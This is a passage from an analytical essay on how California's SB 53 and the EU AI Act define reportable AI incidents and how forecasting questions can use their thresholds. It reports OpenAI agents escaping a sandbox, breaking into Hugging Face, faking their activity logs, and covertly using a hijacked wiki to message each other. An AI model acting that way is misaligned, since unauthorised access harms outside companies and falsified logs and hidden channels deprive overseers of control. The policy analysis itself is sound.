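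The category for deception of the developer requires no injury or damage, so the classification of the break-in depends on it. It applies only if three conditions are all met.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. METR has since reported that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue if the purpose was to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

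The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the statute is narrower. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met because, as far as they knew, the design did not include an attack on a real company.

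Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of the models' actions, and that an incident with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the statute.

That second point is weaker than it looks because this condition is about risk, so it can be met even if the actual harm was small. A model that leaves its test environment and attacks an uninvolved company has shown that it will do two of the things on SB 53's list. The better objection is that the model hasn't shown it could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It is also unclear what baseline "increased" refers to. The agents were as capable the day before the attack as during it, so the break-in may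 have revealed a risk without adding to it.

The break-in probably falls outside SB 53, mainly because of the condition on risk. But this is less clear than the flat statements in the press suggest, and it became less clear after METR's report. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, since that bill's list of safety incidents was wider, but lawyers would have had much the same argument over whether the break-in had increased the risk of a critical harm.

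OpenAI's rules led to a similar dispute. Its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face case qualified. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the break-in did not meet it.

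### "Did not meet the threshold"

The closest thing to an official classification is one remark at the August hearing. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. According to the CalMatters transcript, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on information sharing. He then said, referring to something Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier, that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

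Snow did make the remark, but it is weak evidence for settling a question. He didn't name any of the four kinds of incident or give a reason. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, which were the computing threshold, a spending threshold, injury or death to 50 people and $1 billion. She left out deception, and Snow did not correct her. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Cal OES had considered deception, the one category that might apply. Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, and on the morning he spoke, Lindsay told the committees that OpenAI could not yet give a categorical legal classification.

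Cal OES has not clearly changed its position. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable. The Attorney General has since announced an investigation, so another official may eventually disagree.

### What happens when a forecaster uses a summary

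Few question writers will read the statute, and the available summaries differ in ways that would have changed the answer. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the four kinds of incident but omits the injury requirement. The Assembly's background paper leaves out deception. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes a catastrophic risk as a model that demonstrates the ability to cause harm, and puts the threshold at "50 or more" people, where the statute has "more than 50".

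| Source of the wording | What would count | Does the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, the statute | Four kinds of incident, three of which require death, injury or very large damage | Probably not; deception is arguable |
| Wharton | Tampering, realization of catastrophic risk, loss of control, or deliberate evasion of safeguards | Almost certainly |
| California Assembly, background paper | Incidents causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage | No |
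| KQED | Incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm | No |
| CalMatters, explainer on catastrophic risk | A model that demonstrates the ability to kill or injure 50 or more people, or to cause more than $1 billion of loss | Unclear |

These summaries are reasonable for readers who want to know roughly what the law does. If a question used any of them as its resolution criteria, the criteria would differ from the law, and forecasters who looked up the statute would be answering a different question from those who read only the summary.

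### Three questions about July 2026

Suppose three forecasters had each opened a question on 1 July 2026, covering events before 1 October.

The first question is *Will a critical safety incident, as defined in SB 53, occur?* Snow's remark is the best evidence for No. But unless the criteria defer to Cal OES, Metaculus staff would have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether that demonstrated an increased risk. If they had resolved the question the day after the hearing, they would have missed the finding about the faked logs. No is still the most likely resolution, though annulling the question would be easy to defend. A strict No also requires that no other incident qualified, not even a small accident in which a frontier model escaped control and hurt somebody, and staff could only assume that.

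The second is *Will a frontier developer report a critical safety incident to Cal OES?* Bauer-Kahan asked Snow nearly the same question, and he did not answer yes or no. He said that the companies' disclosures had been voluntary and public, which suggests that OpenAI had not filed a report under SB 53 but leaves open whether another developer had. The state's first annual summary comes out after the question closes, so staff would probably resolve it No for lack of evidence and might later learn that they were wrong.

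Shortening this question to *Will anyone report a critical safety incident?* would be a mistake, because SB 53 also lets members of the public file reports. After weeks of headlines about rogue AI, it would be surprising if nobody had filed one, and a single report from someone who misunderstood the law might be enough to resolve the question Yes.

The third question is *Will an AI system break into an outside company's computers without authorisation?* It resolves Yes on 21 July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had done so. OpenAI and the victim agreed that the break-in had happened. Snow also told the hearing that frontier systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real businesses.

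| Question | Likely result | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident occurs | No, or annulled | Snow's remark | Whether the agents' deception showed a materially increased risk |
| A developer reports one | No, by default | No public sign of a report | Reports are confidential |
| An AI system breaks into an outside company | Yes, on 21 July | Statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face | Whether earlier cases should have counted |

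The third question is by far the easiest to settle, but it should specify whether attacks directed by humans count, because a model had already done most of the work in the Chinese group's espionage campaign. A question about the date of the first such break-in would have been harder to settle. Anthropic found its three cases only by going back through old logs, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report tying OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

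The question also concerns a less serious event. A Yes resolution in July 2026 showed that AI systems could gain unauthorized access to a company's computers, but forecasters who care about mass casualties would have learned only a little about them from it.

### What can be said for the laws

In SB 53's defense, legislators wrote it to prompt reports, and a company can report a borderline case without deciding whether it meets the definition. Vague terms may even help if they lead cautious companies to report cases that a precise rule would miss.

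The high bar also has a purpose, because AI models often misbehave in tests and an office that received a form for every failure would struggle to find the ones that mattered. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies too. After the break-in, Wiener told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

The argument about vagueness mostly succeeds, so forecasters have to write their own criteria. The argument about the high bar is less convincing. Arnold and Llerena object that if only disasters are reportable, the government will learn little from the reports that it doesn't already know. They also point out that a company must judge whether its model deceived it and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though the reports are meant to help find such things out. Because a report requires little more than a date and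 a brief summary, they argue that the law could cover many more events with little extra work, and reserve narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Fortune, 2026).

The bar is not consistently high either. The warehouse worker's broken wrist would qualify, but a model that escapes control and does $900 million of damage without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer has not caused a critical safety incident. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan worried about this kind of case, a very significant cyberattack that does less than $1 billion of damage. Excluding such cases does not seem to spare anyone from trivial reports.

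A lower reporting threshold would help regulators more than forecasters. If California adopted the wider duty that Arnold and Llerena recommend, the break-in would very likely be reportable, as would many minor escapes from test environments. A question about whether a critical safety incident had occurred would then be easier to resolve Yes, but the term would be even less useful to a forecaster estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

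## Should a question use the casualty and damage figures in these laws?

A forecaster who doesn't use SB 53's wording can still use its thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The forecaster would still have to decide which casualties and damage to count, even though the thresholds look like the only part of the definition that needs no interpretation. The legislature's own papers don't explain the figures.

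### Where the numbers came from

The $500 million figure is the oldest of the four. SB 1047 already contained it when California's Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in 2024, before the drafters replaced the term "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by supporters of the bill, calls harms on this scale "extraordinary", but that doesn't explain why the threshold is $500 million rather than $300 million or $2 billion.

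The figures of 100 people and $1 billion appeared together in 2025, in both the first version of the RAISE Act and the July version of SB 53. In both texts, the $1 billion refers to damage to "rights in money or property". That phrase is unusual enough to suggest that one set of drafters had read the other's work, or that both had used the same template.

When SB 53 went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) on 16 July 2025, its casualty threshold was more than 100 people. The committee's analysis for that hearing includes amendments Senator Wiener had accepted, which replace 100 with 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. The analysts explain other changes. For instance, they write that a new revenue threshold of $100 million would spare small startups, and they trace the figure to a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Their discussion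 of the amendments doesn't mention the casualty threshold, which leaves that change among the "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments" even though halving the threshold is a substantive change.

The closest thing to a reason is a remark in the same analysis that the "high threshold" captures "only the most dire situations", but that remark refers to the figure of 100 people, which the amendments were about to remove. When the bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) on 11 September, the threshold was 50 and the remark no longer appeared. There may have been a good argument for the change, but the analyses don't give one. New York and Illinois later copied the figure of 50, so three states now use it.

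The drafters made another change that summer, which supports the opposite reading. In July, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only the single incident was left. In the earlier example of a model that attacks 30 companies, a lawyer who wants to treat the attacks as 30 incidents can point out that the legislature deleted the words that would have joined them.

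### What the numbers count

SB 53's casualty threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and in many attacks the injured outnumber the dead. Summaries of the law often mention only deaths. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which briefs California's senators before they vote, described catastrophic risks as events causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", and both Assembly analyses describe them similarly.

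Deaths are also easier to count than injuries. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so somebody would have to decide whether a night in hospital is enough, probably from news reports that give only the number of people "hurt".

"More than 50" and "at least 50" give different answers only if the toll is exactly 50. The distinction matters more for money, because loss estimates tend to be round numbers. When SB 1047 passed the Assembly, Fortune (2024) described its threshold as property damage "above $500 million", but the bill's wording was "at least", and it did not limit the damage to property. If the only published estimate of a loss is $500 million, the two wordings give opposite answers.

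Which losses a law counts can matter much more than how it words the threshold. The July amendments to SB 53 removed the reference to "rights in money", and the enacted text in AGORA counts "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Suppose a frontier model, acting alone, shuts down a supermarket chain's payment systems for weeks, causing $200 million in repair costs and $1.5 billion in missed sales. An economist would put the loss at well over $1 billion. Under SB 53 the repairs count, and stolen money would too, but it is doubtful whether the missed sales are lost property.

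The legislature explicitly excluded one kind of loss, a fall in the value of shares. The September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that supporters made to address opponents' concerns. It also helps forecasters. In January 2025, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares in a day, and without such an exclusion that event could arguably have passed every dollar threshold in these laws.

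The exclusion for "loss of value of equity" is in its own section after the penalties, so a question writer who copies only the definition of catastrophic risk will leave it out. Because it covers only equity, it would not obviously apply if a rogue trading model destroyed the market for a company's bonds or for a cryptocurrency. It also would not apply if a model stole $2 billion of shares, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

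SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figure for consumer price inflation, but SB 53 does not. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in 2036 will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so a long-running question that uses the unadjusted figure gets slightly easier to resolve Yes every year.

### A calculation

Small disasters are much more common than large ones. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event exceeds a size x falls roughly as x to the power of minus a:

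P(size > x) = C × x^(−a)

Here C is a constant and a measures how quickly large events become rare. To compare two thresholds, divide one probability by the other:

P(size > 50) / P(size > 100) = (100 / 50)^a = 2^a

The constant cancels, so the comparison doesn't require an estimate of how common AI disasters are. Going from $1 billion to $500 million also halves the threshold, so the ratio is again 2^a, where a is the value that fits financial losses.

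Researchers have estimated a for several kinds of harm. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) studied deaths in terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. It found an exponent of 2.38 for the frequency of attacks by number of deaths, which corresponds to an a of 1.38 for the chance that an attack exceeds a given number of deaths. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010) found an a of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed.

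With the terrorism value, an attack is about 2.6 times (2^1.38) as likely to kill more than 50 people as to kill more than 100. With the data breach value, a loss is about 1.6 times (2^0.7) as likely to exceed $500 million as to exceed $1 billion.

These ratios describe a single event, but a forecaster usually wants the chance of at least one event before a deadline. For that chance, the gap narrows as the probabilities rise. The following table assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate.

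| Chance of at least one event above a threshold | Chance above half that threshold, if a = 0.7 | Chance above half that threshold, if a = 1.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 16% | 24% |
| 50% | 68% | 84% |

The same formula can rank the drafting choices described above, using the terrorism value for casualties and the data breach value for money.

| Choice | How many times as many events qualify |
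|---|---|
| 50 deaths instead of 100 | 2.6 |
| Count serious injuries as well as deaths, if there are two for every death | 4.6 |
| "At least 50" instead of "more than 50" | 1.03 |
| $500 million instead of $1 billion | 1.6 |
| Count lost business as well as property, if each is half of the loss | 1.6 |
| Leave $1 billion unadjusted after ten years of 3 percent inflation | 1.2 |

Counting the injured lowers the threshold more than the amendment from 100 to 50 did. If there are two serious injuries for every death, an attack reaches 100 casualties with about 34 deaths. At that ratio, the "more than 50 deaths" in the summaries is a stricter test than the 100 casualties the legislature dropped.

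These estimates are only a rough guide, mainly because there is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate a. The terrorism figure is based on attacks by humans with the weapons they had between 1968 and the mid-2000s. If AI made very large attacks easier, a would be lower and the choice of threshold would matter less. The data-breach figure is based on the number of people affected, not on dollar losses. If the cost per person falls as breaches get bigger, which seems likely, large dollar losses are rarer than 0.7 implies and the ratio should be above 1.6.

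The formula also treats the step from 100 deaths to 50 the same as the step from 10,000 to 5,000, and there is no good reason to expect an industrial accident and an engineered epidemic to follow one curve. Events are also unlikely to be independent, since the first AI disaster might lead governments to shut systems down or might inspire imitators. The calculation can show that halving a threshold might double a small probability, but it isn't accurate enough to convert a forecast at 100 deaths into one at 50.

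### Questions that already use such figures

Several public questions use thresholds close to those in the laws. The forecasts below date from July to December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think now.

The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. American consumer prices have risen by more than a fifth since 2021, so the damage threshold is above $1.2 billion in current money. On 14 November 2025, the community forecast from 135 people was 75 percent. The mean was 64 percent, which suggests that a minority put the chance far lower.

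On Manifold, people bet play money on questions written by other users. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, added to any other damage. An accident that killed 40 people and did $700 million of damage would count as $1.1 billion and qualify. It would not meet the Metaculus question's criteria, which have no rule for adding deaths to dollars, and it would not meet SB 53's threshold unless enough survivors had serious injuries. On 22 July 2025, the market's probability of a qualifying incident was 45 percent by the end of 2027 and 71 percent by the end of 2030.

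The Manifold question covers only a single event and excludes cumulative damage. Yet one of its creator's examples of a qualifying incident is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, and those deaths would probably be spread over months. A commenter also raised a real case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and the commenter wondered whether this already qualified, since a chatbot might have written the bug. Nobody in the exchange disputed the size of the damage, but the creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed and submitted the code.

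Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on AI security, avoided a fixed threshold in his 2024 forecasting questions. He asked how large a disaster AI would cause within a three-day period, measured in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. The AI must be the primary cause, by which he means legally or morally at fault. Deaths in separate accidents add up if they fall within the three days, so fatal self-driving car crashes over one weekend could count as one disaster. A contaminated drug that killed people slowly over a year would count for little, because few of the deaths would fall within any three-day period.

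Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a thinly traded copy of Carlini's question with a deadline of "by 2027". On 16 December 2025 it implied a 21 percent chance of more than 500 deaths or $500 million in damage, and a 15 percent chance of more than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. The first probability is 1.4 times the second, which corresponds to an a of about 0.5. But the chance of more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion was still 10 percent, so no single value of a fits both steps. The three largest brackets had 5 percent each, probably because traders had left them unadjusted rather than because they had judged huge disasters to be that likely.

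| | SB 53 | Metaculus | Manifold, $1 billion question | Carlini's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | At least 100 deaths, or $1 billion in 2021 dollars | $1 billion, with each death worth $10 million | None; the forecaster estimates the size |
| Damage equivalent to one death | About $20 million, and the same for a serious injury | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
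| What money counts | Property, but not share values | Economic damage | Damage, with most stock market swings excluded | Damage |
| One event or a total? | Single incident | One event | Single event | Everything within three days |
| What the AI must do | Contribute materially, in one of three listed ways | Malfunction | Cause the incident directly | Be the primary cause |
| Forecast | None | 75% before 2032 (14 November 2025) | 71% by the end of 2030 (22 July 2025) | 15% above 1,000 deaths or $1 billion (16 December 2025) |

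The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts are less comparable than their matching numbers make them look. Both questions use the figures 100 deaths and $1 billion, and both forecasts came out above 70 percent. But if a criminal tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, the result counts on Manifold and not on Metaculus, which requires a malfunction. Relative to money, Carlini's question gives a death a tenth of the weight that the other two do.

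### One threshold or several?

A shared figure still makes forecasts easier to compare and harder to call rigged. But published numbers influence people even when they carry no information, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen 65.

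A number from a statute has much more authority than one spun on a wheel. Forecasters who have just read about 50 victims may picture a factory accident or a bombing and give too little thought to an attack that kills 20,000. They may also assume that experts chose 50 as the point where a catastrophe begins, but nothing in the committee's papers supports that.

The alternative is to ask the same question at several thresholds, such as 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, with a separate series for financial damage. The answers show how the forecaster thinks probability falls as the death toll rises, so there is no need to borrow a value of a from terrorism. They also reveal inconsistencies, such as a higher probability for 10,000 deaths than for 1,000. The question with the lowest threshold may resolve Yes within a few years, which would test the forecasters' accuracy. If California changes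 its figure again, as it did in 2025, the series will probably already include a threshold near the new one.

Using several thresholds also has drawbacks. Each question gets less attention, and if no AI disaster happens, all five resolve No together, so they measure a forecaster's skill little better than one question would. The list of thresholds can also anchor forecasters, since people tend to spread their probability across the options they see, as the traders on the copy of Carlini's question may have done. Asking for an estimate of the worst toll before showing any thresholds would help.

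On balance, it is better to ask about several thresholds, including 50 and 100 deaths. A writer with room for only one should choose 100, because Metaculus and Manifold forecasters have already given probabilities for it. People who follow AI policy would recognise 50, but the statute's figure includes the seriously injured, so a question about 50 deaths wouldn't match the law.

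## What is a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and can such incidents be counted?

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious, and so is some unlawful discrimination that injures nobody. With a definition this broad, serious incidents should happen every year, so a forecaster can ask how many there will be. That would be an odd question about disasters with more than 50 victims, which are rarer. Counting serious incidents requires deciding what one incident is.

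### The four harms

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to at least one of four harms. The Act leaves most of these words unexplained, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains them, often by borrowing from other EU laws. It treats an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification or temporary downtime. Software deviates in these ways every day, so whether an event counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on whether it leads to one of the harms.

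One outcome that makes an incident serious under the Act is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". Under the draft guidance, serious harm can include temporary impairment of a bodily function or a condition that requires a hospital stay. SB 53 lacks this detail on serious injuries.

Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". The draft's examples of irreversible damage include specialised equipment with no ready replacement, patient records that nobody can restore, and contaminated water. A six-hour blackout that left every transformer intact would probably not qualify, unless someone died because of it.

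The Act also counts "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident, even if nobody is physically harmed. The Act does not say that the infringement must be serious, but under the Commission's draft guidance companies should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. If a hiring system rejected one woman because of her sex, that might be a serious incident under the Act's wording, but probably not under the draft guidance. AI systems help make thousands of decisions about jobs and loans, so this one sentence of guidance could change the annual total more than any improvement in the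 systems.

The last category is serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A ruined €400 lawnmower could meet that test, although under a footnote the scale and monetary value of the harm also matter. SB 53, by comparison, requires more than $1 billion in property damage.

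The European definition also applies regardless of the model's size, whether anyone foresaw the risk, or whether the harm came from a single incident. The hospital dosing software that kills sixty patients one at a time would probably fall outside SB 53 for two reasons, but in Europe the first death would be a serious incident. The American definitions aren't always narrower, though. In California, injuring one person with stolen model weights is a critical safety incident.

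### "Directly or indirectly"

The harm can follow from the incident "directly or indirectly". In its draft, the European Commission proposes that the incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

In the draft's examples of indirect harm, a human usually takes the last step, but the draft still treats the AI system as an indirect cause. A physician chooses the wrong treatment after relying on a system's incorrect analysis of a medical scan. A doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot because a system classified the patient as low risk. A lender turns down a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable, and an employer never sees good candidates because software discarded their CVs based on gender or ethnicity.

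California left open whether to measure a model's share of the work or the outcome's dependence on the model. The European draft clearly chooses dependence, but the words "in its concrete form" may make its test too broad. Suppose the Chinese espionage group's own experts could have stolen the same files by hand three months later. The theft that took place, in that month and by that route, still depended on the model. Taken literally, the test would count almost any use of AI that changed how or when a harm happened.

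The draft counts an incident only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or in a way that amounts to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It excludes incidents caused by unexpected use or unexpected user mistakes. This raises a milder form of the foreseeability problem in SB 53, because only the misuse has to be foreseeable, not the disaster.

The counterfactual test also works badly when several systems cause a harm together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. It gives the example of the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination between the sellers. Pricing software for petrol stations may not fall under the reporting duty, but systems that do could interact in the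 same way.

If two systems from different providers interact and cause harm that would not have happened without both, each system is a cause, and both providers must report the same event. If either system alone would have done the same damage, a literal reader could conclude that neither was a cause, because removing one would have changed nothing, and that neither provider has to report.

### Still a draft

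The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost two months late, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have issued one by early December 2026. The guidance is much less urgent now that the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed.

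The draft has gaps that matter for counting incidents. It gives only an ellipsis where there should be an example of how the rules apply to medical devices, and the Commission promises to explain later how the Act fits with several other reporting laws.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying the serious-incident threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition's vague and undefined terms. Spain's AI supervisory agency has already published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. If other countries do the same and their guides differ, the EU total will combine incidents counted by different criteria.

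### Who has to report?

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents, but the duty to report them comes from Article 73 and falls on providers of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit, policing, border control and other areas that Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys.

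The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national body that polices products, in each country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, under the draft the provider reports in the country where the deployer, the organisation that was using the system, has its place of business. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 73*, which presents the text as amended this July, some reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor.

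A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states;
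- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for everything else.

These deadlines are short, so Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and finish it later. The draft recommends an initial report on an infrastructure failure even before anyone knows whether the damage is irreversible. Some of those reports will therefore describe events that turn out not to be serious incidents.

Deployers, such as hospitals or banks, must also report any serious incident they identify. They must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then the relevant authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. An authority can therefore receive reports of the same incident from both the provider and the deployer. It must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on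 it, so the Commission should have a total for the whole EU.

### Serious incidents that nobody has to report

A system can cause a serious incident without being high-risk. Providers of many high-risk systems have only a limited duty to report, because other EU laws already require reports from their industries.

For medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The dosing software that killed sixty patients would probably be a medical device, so its provider would have to report the deaths under the medical-device rules rather than the AI Act. Article 73 sets the same limit for providers in the high-risk areas who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The AI Act's reporting rules don't cover AI inside cars, aircraft and ships at all.

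The draft applies this relief to AI that runs water, gas, electricity or road traffic, because two EU directives on critical services already require incident reports there. In the draft's examples, a provider whose system cuts power mainly to low-income districts reports this under the AI Act as discrimination, but a provider whose system wrecks a substation reports it under other rules. The two-day deadline for infrastructure would then cover few incidents.

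The draft's reading may not be upheld, because Article 73 eases reporting duties only for providers who are themselves subject to equivalent rules, and a software firm that sells a control system to a grid operator may not be. If the firm has to report, the number of AI Act reports about infrastructure will rise even with no change in the grid itself.

| Event | Serious incident under Article 3(49)? | Report under Article 73? | Other route |
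|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system rejects women at a large employer | Yes | Yes, within 15 days | None needed |
| A car's driving software kills a pedestrian | Yes | No | Vehicle rules |
| Diagnostic software, sold as a medical device, misses a tumour and the patient dies | Yes | No | Medical-device rules |
| Control software destroys a substation | Yes, if the damage is irreversible | No, on the draft's reading | EU rules on critical services |
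| A general chatbot persuades a man to kill himself | Probably | No, because the chatbot is not high-risk | The duty on general-purpose models, if the model is powerful enough |
| Thieves copy a leading model's weights and hurt nobody | Doubtful | No | The duty on general-purpose models |

A forecaster who asks how many serious incidents will happen in the EU needs data from vehicle, medical and energy regulators, none of which have to classify their cases under Article 3(49). If the forecaster instead asks how many serious incidents providers will report under Article 73, the data should come from reports under a single law, but the count will leave out a large share of the deaths.

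### The separate duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 covers the developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared governments in July 2025 and found that only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

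These developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, does. Its text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents but isn't bound by the Code's deadlines.

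| Harm | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
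| When the deadline starts running | When the provider or deployer learns of the incident | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, and requires no casualties or minimum loss. It therefore covers a theft of weights that hurt nobody, which California's law would miss. But Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. A lawyer could therefore argue that a report of a harmless theft follows the Code but isn't a report of a "serious incident". Article 3(49) also defines the term only for AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 55 covers the models inside them, so the Commission has had to explain in separate guidelines how it applies the term to models.

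After the initial report, developers who follow the Code send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They may combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period into one report.

The number of developers required to report could also change. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold or using other measures. If it does, the number of reports could fall even as models become more dangerous.

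### A report that fits no category

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

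Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and neither side has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly fall under any of the Code's deadlines. The Next Web points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and it isn't known whether the model behind these agents was.

The same doubt affects the Hugging Face break-in, which Bastians and Herbosch say OpenAI also disclosed to the AI Office. OpenAI attributed that attack mainly to an unreleased internal research model. However, the Code's commitment on incidents covers "the entire model lifecycle", and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models involved as unreleased. If unreleased models were excluded, some of the most alarming incidents would fall outside Article 55, since companies test their most powerful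 models before they sell them. Bastians and Herbosch warn that even though the break-in was reportable, future incidents may not be.

Suppose a forecaster had asked in August 2026, *Will OpenAI report a serious incident under Article 55 before 2027?* The Commission has confirmed receiving "an incident report", but not that the incident was serious in the legal sense, or that OpenAI sent the report under Article 55 rather than as a courtesy. One resolver could reasonably choose Yes, and another could reasonably annul the question. The question *Will the Commission confirm that OpenAI has sent it an incident report?* would have resolved Yes without dispute.

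### Choices that change the count

The question *How many serious incidents will be reported in the EU in 2028?* leaves at least six choices open, although most readers would find it clear and a spokesperson might one day answer it with a number.

The first is whether to include general-purpose models. Article 73 reports go mostly to national authorities and Article 55 reports go to the AI Office, so an official figure may cover only one of them.

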